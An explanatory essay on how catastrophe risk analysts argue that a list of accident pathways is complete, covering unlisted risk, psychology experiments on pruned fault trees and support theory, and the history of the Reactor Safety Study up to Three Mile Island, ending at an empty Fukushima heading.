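# Unknown unknowns in catastrophe risk: arguing that a list of pathways is complete, and finding the assumptions a model hides

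## What a claim of completeness says

Catastrophe risk analysts try to estimate the probability of rare and very damaging events, such as a reactor meltdown, the loss of a spacecraft with its crew, or human extinction. Such events have too few past cases, if any, to estimate their probability by counting, as one can with road accidents. Analysts instead list the causal sequences that could end in the catastrophe (its pathways), estimate a probability for each, and add the probabilities up. Engineers developed this method, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), for nuclear power plants in the 1970s.

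A small total probability means the catastrophe is unlikely only if the list omits nothing important and the model behind each entry rests on true assumptions. Either condition can fail because of an unknown unknown, a possibility the analysts have not thought of, as opposed to one they know about but cannot quantify. Since analysts cannot inspect a possibility they have not thought of, they have to argue for completeness indirectly. What they must prove depends on what "risk" and "complete" mean.

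### Three questions, and the one that limits the others

The usual definition comes from two engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s (their word for a pathway), a probability p and a measure of damage x. The risk is the whole set:

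R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" because multiplying makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. They preferred a curve whose height at any level of damage is the probability of suffering at least that much. To draw it, the analyst ranks the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. Paté-Cornell still cites the definition in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, a 2025 overview.

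Everything in the set depends on the answer to "what can happen?". Suppose the list omits a scenario with probability p* and damage x*. The table has no row for it, so nobody estimates either number, and the curve is too low by p* at every damage level up to x*. Estimating the existing rows more carefully does not fix this. Kaplan and Garrick mention a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked beforehand whether it was risky to put his hand in, he would have said of course not, because a snake was not among the scenarios he would have considered.

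In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) later wrote the set of triplets with a subscript "c" for "complete". He explained that the analyst wants all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". Asking for only the important ones is a much weaker demand, and it leaves open what they must be important for.

### Listed and unlisted risk

Kaplan and Garrick ask for categories that do not overlap, so that no event appears on the list twice. For such categories the total probability of the catastrophe is a plain sum:

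P(total) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N + u

Here u is the unlisted risk, the probability of the catastrophe through pathways that are not on the list. Suppose the list has ten pathways, each with a probability of one in a million per year, which add up to one in 100,000. If the unlisted risk is one in 10,000 per year, the true total is eleven in 100,000, which is eleven times the figure the analysts would report. Halving all ten listed probabilities would then reduce the true total by less than 5 percent.

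| Unlisted risk per year | True total per year | Listed share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1.01 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 100,000 | 9% |

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, call the last column the completeness factor, which is the probability from known causes divided by the probability from all causes. They also give the total probability for the case where a known and an unknown cause could both occur. If the two are independent, the total is the sum of their probabilities minus the product. Subtracting the product makes little difference for rare events (one in a billion in the bottom row).

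They point out that ordinary PRA implicitly sets the factor to 1. This biases the total downward, because estimates for listed pathways can be too high or too low, but omissions can only lower the total. The reported figure will be too low unless the analysts happened to overestimate the listed pathways by enough to offset the omissions.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The nuclear industry sorts the uncertainties in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) into three kinds. *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) traces this division to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same division in its 2017 guidance on PRA uncertainty.

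Parameter uncertainty is doubt about an input number, such as how often a certain type of valve sticks. Analysts put a probability distribution on the number and carry it through the calculation. Model uncertainty arises when experts could represent some part of the plant in several ways and have not agreed on one. The NRC's example is how the seals of a reactor coolant pump behave once they lose their cooling. Analysts usually choose one model and check how much the result changes with another. Completeness uncertainty comes from what the analysis leaves out, knowingly or not.

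In the example of the ten pathways, parameter uncertainty is about whether the third pathway has a probability of one in a million or three in a million, and completeness uncertainty is about how large u is. The error band on a published estimate normally reflects only parameter uncertainty. A band from half to twice the reported one in 100,000 could describe the uncertainty in the inputs perfectly, and the true total of eleven in 100,000 would still lie far outside it. Everett and Dezfuli object to such bands because the bands give decision-makers the false impression that the analysis has dealt with uncertainty.

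The NRC divides completeness uncertainty into omissions that analysts know about and omissions they do not. To save resources, analysts may leave out fires started by earthquakes if they expect them to add little to the risk. They may also leave out the effect of a badly run organization on the safety of its plant, because there is no accepted method for modeling it. For many known omissions, analysts can do a bounding calculation, in which they assume something worse than is realistic and show that the contribution to risk is still small. They cannot do this for unknown unknowns, because they have to know what they are bounding. For those, the NRC relies on safety margins and on defense in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that no single failure gets through them all.

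### Why logical completeness is cheap

A list that covers every possibility is easy to write, because any division into "X" and "not X" covers them all. For example, an accident comes either from one of the ten listed pathways or from something else.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the large American probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power published in 1975, argued that the true list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so even a careful analysis could not produce trustworthy results. Kaplan and Garrick conceded that the critics had a point about the method. To fix the problem, they added row N + 1, "other", which contains every scenario not listed elsewhere and so makes the list "logically complete". They admitted that this looks like a trick.

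The row has no content. It lists no component an engineer could test and no failure rate anyone could look up, and its damage x is as unknown as its probability. Exhaustive divisions help when analysts can search each part. Kaplan recommends starting from a clear description of the "as-planned" scenario, in which everything goes right, and treating every accident as a departure from it. "As planned or not as planned" is also exhaustive, and just as empty at first. It becomes useful once analysts go through the plan step by step and ask what could start a departure at each point.

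Kaplan and Garrick thought that the "other" row was a little more than a trick. It replaces an emotional question (what about the things you have not thought of?) with a numerical one (what probability should this row have?). There is some evidence about that probability, because no scenario in the row has ever occurred. If one had, it would be on the list by name. We can use that fact to revise the row's probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence.

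If unlisted accidents arrive at a constant rate of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of reactors has about a 90 percent chance of running for 1,000 reactor-years without one. At a rate of one in a million, the chance is 99.9 percent. Such a record therefore barely favors the lower rate, although the difference between the two rates separates the bottom row of the table from the second. A surprise also moves onto the list as soon as it happens, so an industry that meets a new kind of accident every ten years shows no accidents in its "other" row, just like an industry that has never met one. How often past lists had to grow would be better evidence.

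Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, argue that no probability can be calculated for the row. They hold that a probability needs an event the analyst can specify from the information available at the time, and an undiscovered failure mode does not qualify. Their example is from the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant whose Unit 1 shut down automatically in December 1995. Three of the unit's 57 control rods stopped about six steps (under three inches) short of full insertion. The rods had passed their drop test after the last refueling, but fuel assemblies that had already spent time in the reactor had become prone to buckling, which nobody had anticipated in reactors of that type. The shutdown still worked because the designers had allowed more margin than the known failures required.

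The two pairs of authors mean different things by probability. For Kaplan and Garrick it measures a state of knowledge, so a person can have some degree of belief about a category marked "other". Philosophers of science debate the same category, which they call the catch-all hypothesis. Under either meaning of probability, the number for "other" cannot come from the fault analysis of the plant, because the category contains nothing to analyze. The objection has persisted, and in a 2018 talk Garrick named incompleteness as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out above all others.

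### Complete enough for a decision

The claim worth defending is that whatever the list omits is too improbable to change the decision. This is weaker than claiming logical completeness and, unlike that claim, it can turn out to be false. It also gives a meaning to Kaplan's "important" scenarios, as those that would change what somebody ought to do.

If a decision-maker will accept a total probability of up to L, and the listed pathways add up to K, the claim is that the unlisted risk, u, is smaller than L − K. With a limit of one in 10,000 and a listed sum of one in 100,000, u has to be below nine in 100,000. If the listed sum were nine in 100,000, u would have to be below one in 100,000, and the analysts would need a far better argument while knowing no more about what they had missed.

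American reactor regulation follows this logic closely. The NRC's *RG 1.174* (2018) is a guide for plant owners who use PRA to justify changes to the terms of their license. If a change would add between one in a million and one in 100,000 per year to the frequency of core damage, the agency will normally consider it only if the owner can reasonably show that the plant's total is below one in 10,000 per year. The PRA may leave out whole classes of hazard, provided the owner demonstrates that including them would not affect the decision. An argument in words may be enough when the calculated figures are well below the guideline, but when they come close, the NRC expects a convincing case and sometimes further modeling. The owner can also keep an omission from affecting the decision by designing the change so that it does not touch the operating conditions missing from the analysis, but this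 works only for omissions the owner knows about.

Kaplan and Garrick started from the same point but drew a bolder conclusion, that incompleteness cannot by itself count for one option over another, because every option has an "other" row, including the decision not to build reactors. They are right that abstaining has unforeseen consequences too. But the rows cancel only if they are of similar size, and there is little reason to expect that when one option is familiar and the other new. Everett and Dezfuli note that known causes can be a small fraction of the total, especially for new systems. A choice between an old technology and a new one may well depend on u.

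### When a false assumption is a missing pathway

In practice, searching for missing pathways overlaps a great deal with searching for false assumptions, although the first concerns the length of the list and the second the quality of its entries. The NRC accepts that completeness uncertainty can be regarded as one aspect of model uncertainty, but treats it separately because of its importance.

One of the NRC's own examples, with numbers added, shows the overlap. A cooling system has two pumps, and the analysts are unsure whether an emergency requires one of them or both. Suppose each pump fails once in a thousand demands, independently of the other. If one pump is enough, the system fails only when both do, which has a probability of one in a million. If both are needed, the system fails when either does, and the probability is almost two in a thousand. Analysts who wrongly assume that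 one pump is enough will count the sequence "one pump stops, the other keeps running" as a success, so their list omits a pathway about two thousand times as likely as the one it includes. In a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into combinations of smaller ones, the only mistake is an "and" at the top where there should be an "or". Checking the inputs would not reveal it, because the pump failure rates are correct. Even tripling those rates would raise the calculated probability only to nine in a million.

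An assumption like this is load-bearing, meaning that the conclusion fails if it is false. It is hidden if the analysts rely on it without stating it. The false assumptions that remove pathways are those that determine what counts as a failure, or which failures can happen together. A wrong failure rate changes one p but leaves the list as it was. Another of the NRC's examples is whether the equipment in a room keeps working after the room loses its cooling. If the analysts assume that it does, they never list the loss of cooling as the start of an accident.

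A single assumption can replace the whole list. Aven and Zio (2010), in *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment*, describe how designers of hazardous plants traditionally built them to withstand the worst accidents they considered credible. They reasoned that a plant that survives the worst cases is protected "by definition" against every lesser one, so they didn't need to list the lesser ones or ask how likely they were. The first full-scale PRA of a nuclear plant undermined this reasoning by showing that the accidents that contributed most to the risk were not necessarily the ones the designers had prepared for.

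## Whether people notice missing branches in a fault tree

Someone has to judge what number goes in the row marked "other", and they can do that reasonably only if they have some sense of how much the list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people have that sense, using a problem most adults know something about.

### The car that will not start

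The three psychologists drew a fault tree for a car that fails to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". They asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and say how many delays each branch caused. One group saw the full tree. Two other groups saw pruned trees, each missing three of the named branches. The psychologists told every group in the instructions that the categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

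Students who noticed the gap in a pruned tree should have moved the share of the missing branches into "other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers, shown here as percentages:

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Pruned tree A (29 students) | Pruned tree B (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
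| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "other" should have received | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

On tree A, "other" should have risen sixfold but did not quite double. Even that rise came mostly from the requirement that the answers add up to 100. Someone who never thought of the missing branches would spread the 100 failures over the remaining branches in the old proportions, giving 12.8 percent to "other" and 43.2 percent to the battery. The students gave 14.0 and 43.2 percent. On tree B, the same calculation gives 16.7 percent for "other". The students gave 22.7 percent, so they noticed something, but far too little.

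In their 1978 study, Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree gave "other" 6.0 percent. The 16 who saw tree A gave it 21.5 percent, about half the 44.1 percent implied by the full-tree answers. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as laypeople, which seems a little harsh. A mechanic who never thought of the missing branches would have given "other" about 10 percent, so the mechanics made roughly a third of the needed adjustment, while students given the same tree made almost none of it. The groups were small, but a later paper also suggests that expertise helps. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject still adjusted too little for pruned branches, but came closer than people who knew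 less.

In these tasks the total was fixed at 100 failures, so omitting a branch could only shift failures to other branches. A risk analyst does not know the total in advance. In a second study, the psychologists also asked how likely starting failures were from all causes together, and people who had seen a pruned tree judged them less likely than people who had seen the full tree did. This result is more worrying for anyone estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because the missing branches lowered the perceived total as well as distorting its parts.

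Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how the tree presented the causes it included. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some branches had only small effects. Splitting one branch into two made people think it was more important, although it covered the same faults. An analyst can therefore change how important a cause seems just by redrawing the diagram.

These results should be applied to catastrophes with caution, because the "correct" figures are the answers of people who saw the full tree, and nobody compared them with repair records. Even with the full tree, mechanics attributed 41 percent of failures to the battery and students 26 percent, so at least one group was wrong. The experiment shows that people's answers depend on which branches they see, but it doesn't show which tree produces better answers.

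The other limit is that the missing causes were familiar. Anyone who has driven for a few years has heard of ignition trouble, and the students gave it 14 percent when it was listed, so they had overlooked something they already knew. An unknown unknown in a reactor may be something nobody building the fault tree knows about. People probably make no more allowance for that than for a faulty ignition, but the experiment doesn't show how much less they would make. Its ratios (a factor of three for students, two for mechanics) are therefore not a reliable correction for an engineer's "other" row.

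### Availability, ambiguity and credibility

The students may have failed to think of the missing causes. Psychologists call this an effect of availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation and two others.

One explanation for a small "other" is ambiguity. A student may think of a missing cause but file it under a remaining branch, since an ignition fault could pass for an "other engine problem". The other explanation is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree knew the subject and included every common cause, in which case a small "other" is a sensible inference and not a reasoning error.

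Russo and Kolzow tested credibility by varying the cover story that came with the tree. They isolated availability by observing separately which causes people could think of for the fault, and assessed ambiguity by looking at how people sorted causes into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to the validity of such estimates, and that ambiguity worsened the problem wherever a tree's designers could not eliminate it. Participants had clear ideas about what makes a fault tree credible, but these explained none of the shortfall in "other".

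The result affects which remedy is likely to work. Better drafting can partly fix ambiguity, by following the old rule that categories must not overlap. If credibility had been the cause, a plain warning that the tree was incomplete might have been enough. Availability is harder to deal with, because someone who accepts that the list is incomplete still has to think of what is missing, or at least guess how much is missing.

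### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, put the fault-tree result into a general account of how people judge probability. In standard probability theory, a probability belongs to an event, so two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions, which they call hypotheses. Each hypothesis A has some support, s(A), which stands for how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the support:

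P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The theory's main assumption concerns "unpacking", which means replacing a general description with a list of the specific possibilities it covers. If A covers two possibilities that cannot both occur, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Spelling out what a description covers can therefore add support but never remove any.

Suppose a driver is deciding whether a fault lies in the battery or in "something else", and each has a support of 4. The judged probability of "something else" is 4/8, or 50 percent. If "something else" becomes "the starting system, the ignition, or something else", with supports of 3, 3 and 2, the alternatives to the battery have a total support of 8, and their judged probability rises to 8/12, or 67 percent. The battery drops from 50 to 33 percent, although the driver has learned nothing about the car. Pruning a fault tree does the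 reverse by packing named causes into a vague "other" that has less support than they had separately.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 59 junior doctors at Stanford. They described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All of them knew that the patient had exactly one condition and that their answers should add up to 100 percent.

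With the short list, the doctors gave "none of the above" a probability of 50 percent. With the long list, they gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69 percent, although together these cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Gastroenteritis fell from 31 percent to 16. The short list did not mention appendicitis, but most doctors would probably think of it first for pain in that spot, so it is unlikely that many of them had overlooked it. People seem to judge a possibility more likely when it is named, even if they already had it in mind.

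Another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues supports that reading. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 experienced physicians at Tel Aviv University and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14 percent for dying in the hospital, 26 percent for leaving the hospital but dying within a year, 55 percent for living between one and ten years, and 69 percent for living longer than that. Because exactly one of these outcomes must happen, the probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but the averages add up to 164 percent. No physician forgets that a patient might live for another five years, so forgetting cannot explain the excess. Each physician gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the outcomes grouped together as "anything else".

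Redelmeier and colleagues argue that the physicians did not take the question as a hint that the outcome was plausible, because they knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes. They also asked medical students in Toronto about the same patient. Half judged the chance that he would survive his stay in the hospital, and half judged the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78 and 21 percent. If people simply overrated whatever they were asked about, these would have added up to well over 100.

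Support theory predicts a sum of exactly 100 percent in a two-way case like this, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found sums both above and below 100 percent and proposed an extension of the theory. The dispute is about the exact formula. It leaves largely unchanged the finding that matters for a list of pathways, which is that people discount whatever the list does not name.

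### When a longer list misleads

The heart attack study suggests that a longer list does not always bring people closer to the truth. All four groups of physicians gave estimates above the frequencies in the medical literature, and together their estimates added up to 164 percent. The mistake was easy to spot because the probabilities of four mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100 percent. A risk analyst who adds up separately judged probabilities for ten pathways to a meltdown has no such check, because the total is what the analysis is supposed to find.

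Vividness makes this worse. In a study Slovic and colleagues report, students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from various causes. The participants put deaths from tornadoes at 564, when the true figure was 99, and deaths from asthma at 506, when it was 1,886. A list of pathways that focuses on dramatic accidents could inflate the total in the same way. Slovic and colleagues argue that merely discussing a remote hazard can make it seem more likely, regardless of the evidence. They cite the early debate over recombinant DNA, in which scientists raised hypothetical dangers and soon regretted it as the public came to treat those dangers as real. That is an anecdote, and people can disagree about how worried the public should have been.

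Putting a probability next to each item can have the opposite effect. *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) reports an experiment in which 390 people were told that everyone had a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some saw only this total, others also saw a list of seven kinds of flea that carried the infection, and a third group saw the same list with a percentage for each flea, adding up to 58. The infection seemed less likely to people who saw the percentages, but the list alone did not have this effect. In further experiments, learning about another low-probability cause made an outcome seem less likely even when that cause raised its actual probability. Karmarkar and Kupor think that people do something closer to averaging the small numbers than to adding them.

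Participants in the flea experiment answered on a scale from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", so the experiment measured impressions rather than numerical estimates. Still, a probabilistic risk assessment usually presents its results as a column of small probabilities, so an analyst who finds another pathway and adds it to the table may leave readers more reassured than before.

### Attempts at correction

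A warning does little by itself. The car experiment included one, along with an explicit row for everything else, yet the students who saw tree A answered as if the missing branches did not exist. Training in probability somewhat reduces overconfidence, a related problem. In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people chose which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. They gave odds above 50 to 1 for over half of their answers. Another group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and how to match confidence to accuracy, and gave odds of 50 to 1 or higher for about a third of their answers. Only 83 percent of those answers were correct, although odds of 50 to 1 imply 98 percent.

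Another option is to ask for frequencies instead of probabilities, since Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking had a weaker effect on frequency judgments. This is at best a partial fix, because the car experiment asked for counts out of 100 and people still missed most of the gap.

Redelmeier and colleagues say that no simple method eliminates the unpacking effect. They recommend breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, so that one specific diagnosis does not compete with an unspecified "anything else". Listing more possibilities can change decisions. They gave 148 medical students a description of a woman with a fever and headache who had long taken steroids for lupus. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 percent of the students recommended a CT scan of her head. When it also named four more serious conditions,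 32 percent did. The study did not establish whether she needed the scan, so it does not show that the longer list improved the students' decisions.

The same doubt applies to the premortem, a planning exercise in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down the reasons. It directly addresses availability by making people search for causes before they estimate anything, and it can reveal a pathway to investigate. But support theory predicts that a team with a longer list of reasons will think failure more likely, whether or not its first estimate was too low. A drop in the team's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the exercise worked. Better evidence would be that the causes it identified were later found to be real, or that teams who used it forecast more accurately than teams who did not.

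## How the Reactor Safety Study built its accident sequences

Nuclear engineers in the early 1970s had less experience to draw on than the car mechanics, because no commercial reactor of the kind then running in the United States had melted its fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted a probability for a major accident anyway. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock describes Rasmussen's plan to calculate the probability of each of a vast number of chains of component failures and add up the results.

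The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400 after its report number. About 60 people worked on it over three years. They estimated the probability of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors they expected by 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance each year of a core melt at one of them.

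The Reactor Safety Study based these figures on two plants. At Surry in Virginia, the water that cools the core stays under pressure and heats a separate steam circuit. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the water boils inside the reactor.

### From a broken pipe to a list of sequences

Rasmussen's team began with initiating events, which are failures or disturbances that the safety systems must handle, such as a broken cooling pipe or the loss of outside power. The team then allowed for any of these systems to fail, whereas licensing analyses at the time assumed that they would work at some minimum level.

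The Reactor Safety Study originally planned to use only fault trees, but found them poorly suited to tracing how safety systems affect one another during an accident. For that it used event trees, which it adapted from the decision trees that business analysts use. An event tree starts with the initiating event and moves forward in time, branching at each safety function into success or failure. Each route through the tree is an accident sequence, and those that end in a release of radioactivity are the pathways the analysts are looking for.

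The study's first appendix, the NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), works through a broken pipe. Five things have to go right afterward:

- The chain reaction stops.
- Emergency water cools the core.
- Sprays or filters remove radioactive material from the air in the containment, the leaktight building around the reactor.
- Other equipment removes heat from the containment.
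- The containment stays intact.

Five functions with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 sequences. To simplify the example, the team dropped the first function and split core cooling into an early phase, which injects cold water, and a later phase, which recirculates it. This again gave 32 sequences, many of which made no physical sense. If the early injection fails, the core melts, so it no longer matters whether recirculation works, and the containment will eventually fail. If heat removal from the containment fails, the containment bursts and the recirculation pumps stop. The team removed the impossible or irrelevant combinations, which left 12 sequences, and added a thirteenth for a loss of electric power, which disables almost everything at once.

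A second event tree covered how the containment might fail once the core had melted, for example through a steam explosion or a slow rise in pressure. For a large pipe break at a plant like Surry, combining every branch of the two trees would have given about 4,000 sequences, of which the team kept about 150. Deleting the rest made the work manageable, but each deletion depended on a claim about physics, and if the claim was wrong, the list lost a pathway that could actually happen.

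### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

To give each branch a probability, the analysts needed to know how often each safety system would fail. Few of these systems had failed often enough to estimate a rate from past failures, so the team built a fault tree for each one. They started with the system's failure and worked backward to events they had data for, such as a valve sticking, an operator making a mistake, or a technician leaving a pump out of service after maintenance.

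Analysts read the results off a fault tree as cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic failures that is enough to make the system fail. It is minimal if removing any one failure from the combination would let the system survive. Suppose that two pumps, A and B, draw water from one tank, T, and either pump can do the job. The minimal cut sets are {T} and {A, B}. If the failures are rare and independent, the probability of losing the system is approximately

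P(system fails) ≈ P(T) + P(A) × P(B)

Cut sets with one member deserve the most attention, because each is a single fault that defeats the whole system. At the pressurized-water plant, the high-pressure injection system, the low-pressure injection system and the containment sprays all drew on the same storage tank. Each system's fault tree included the tank, so combining the trees before calculating revealed it as a single point of failure. Multiplying the three systems' failure probabilities would have treated it as three separate tanks.

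One of the study's fault tree analysts later wrote a computer program that ranks basic failures and cut sets by how much they contribute to system failure. *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis* (Lambert, 1975) presents it as a way to find weaknesses in a design. Such a ranking can only include failures that somebody has already put in the tree.

### Two pumps and one common cause

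The storage tank was easy to find because it was on the drawings, but many shared causes don't appear there. A flood may disable two pumps in the same room, or a technician may adjust both pumps wrongly. When one event disables several components that were assumed to fail independently, engineers call it common-cause failure (the study's term is common-mode failure).

For two pumps that each fail once in a thousand demands, the chance of losing both is one in a million, as long as the failures are independent. Now suppose the analysts have overlooked a common cause that disables both pumps with a probability of one in 100,000. The true figure is then

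0.000001 + 0.00001 = 0.000011

which is eleven times what they calculated. In the language of cut sets, they listed {A, B} and missed {C}, where C is the common cause.

This common cause would be hard to spot in the maintenance records because it accounts for only about one in every hundred failures of either pump. Adding backups also makes a design's calculated safety depend more on the assumption that failures are independent. With a third pump, the calculated probability of losing all three would fall to one in a billion. But if the same common cause can disable the third pump too, adding it would not help much. The true probability would stay at about one in 100,000, and the calculation would be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

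Earlier reliability studies had predicted failure rates so low that they contradicted ordinary experience, and Rasmussen's team blamed neglected dependencies. The NRC names the search for common-cause failures as the most uncertain part of the study. Where the team had no good evidence about dependence, they sometimes took the geometric mean of the results for complete independence and complete dependence. For the two pumps, that would be the square root of 0.000001 × 0.001, or about three in 100,000. This is much closer to the truth than one in a million, but no evidence about the pumps supports choosing the midpoint.

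The team also had some evidence that their approach worked. Their calculated failure probabilities for whole systems closely matched the record where one existed. This was a good test of the fault trees for those systems, but it could not test a sequence in which several systems failed together, because no such sequence had been recorded.

### Working backward from melted fuel

In the executive summary, the team argues for completeness by working backward from the harm. They first identified every significant source of radioactivity at a plant and concluded that a large release could happen only if fuel in the reactor melted. Fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the cooling carries away, which can happen in two broad ways. Either the plant loses its cooling water and the emergency supply fails, or a disturbance requires a shutdown and the shutdown or the removal of leftover heat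 fails. Every route to a disaster must pass through one of these conditions, so analysts who work backward from them should find every route.

The team thought their approach made it unlikely that they had missed an accident that would significantly change the overall risk, but they did not claim to have proved the list complete.

The argument is strong at the top of the tree, where physics allows only a few ways for fuel to overheat. It is weaker further down, because there is no such limit on the ways a pump or cable can fail or an operator can misunderstand the plant. A tree can include the branch "emergency cooling fails" but omit the event that will cause the failure. The probability given for that branch is then too low, and a reviewer who checks the tree for missing branches will not find the omission.

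Working backward also does not supply probabilities. The team knew that sabotage might melt a core, but they found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attempt it, so they did not fully cover it. The total of one in 20,000 therefore leaves out at least one known pathway.

### The Browns Ferry fire

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama tested the study before its final report was published. On March 22, 1975, a worker was using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the flame ignited the foam sealant. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems, but the operators used other pumps to keep the core covered with water, and no fuel melted.

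The study's trees already included a loss of emergency cooling, but the August 1974 draft had no detailed analysis of a fire as the common cause. The final report added one, which put the chance of a core melt from such a fire at about 20 percent of the chance from all other causes together. The report concluded that the overall result still held.

The conclusion was reasonable for that one fire, but the team reached it when they already knew from the fire what to look for. Later work suggests that fires mattered more. In 1990 the NRC published new risk assessments of five plants, including the two from the original study. At Surry, the estimated core-damage frequency from fires was about a quarter of that from failures inside the plant's own systems. At Peach Bottom it was more than four times that from such failures, so a class of accident that the 1975 analysts had treated briefly could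 outweigh the ones they had studied in detail.

### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study's figures so strongly that the NRC set up an outside review in 1977. They objected especially to the executive summary, which said that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. In a later history, the NRC judged that the summary stated its low probabilities with a confidence that hid how uncertain they were.

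The review group, under the physicist Harold Lewis, reported in 1978. It supported event trees and fault trees as a method and recommended that the NRC use them more. It could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the error bands were much too narrow, partly because the study had not handled common-cause failures adequately. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, had commissioned its own reviews, and its comparison found that they generally agreed with Lewis's group.

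The group held that no event tree or fault tree can be complete in the mathematical sense, and that analysts can only try to show, with reasonable assurance, that what they left out contributes little to the risk. Rasmussen's team had claimed something close to this, but the group disagreed with them about how much assurance the study provided. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

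The group also complained that the NRC was still concentrating on large pipe breaks, even though Rasmussen's team had found that small pipe breaks, ordinary disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room made it look as if the valve had closed. The emergency pumps started as they should, but the operators, misled by the water level, thought the system was too full and cut back the flow. About half the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity escaped.

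Defenders of the study argued that this accident was on its list. A stuck relief valve has the same effect as a small pipe break, and the team had ranked small breaks among the most important initiating events. The presidential commission that investigated the accident went further, concluding from the study's own probabilities that people should have expected an accident like this within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had by then accumulated.

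That is a fair point about how the accident began. The study put the smallest class of pipe breaks at about one in 1,000 per reactor-year, so 400 reactor-years would produce 0.4 of them on average. The argument fails for how the accident ended, because the study put a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, which gives only a 2 percent chance of one in the same period. But the defenders were right that the study had predicted that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant, which earlier studies had not made clear.

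The Reactor Safety Study's event tree had one branch for emergency cooling that worked and another for cooling that failed. At Three Mile Island, the cooling worked until the operators turned it down. The study's fault trees did include human error, but mostly people failing to do something or leaving equipment in the wrong state after maintenance. They did not model a crew that misread the plant and deliberately overrode a working safety system.

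This was imaginable, because much the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, and operators cut back the emergency flow. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had reactors from the same manufacturer, but the Three Mile Island operators were never warned about the 1977 incident.

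### Fukushima

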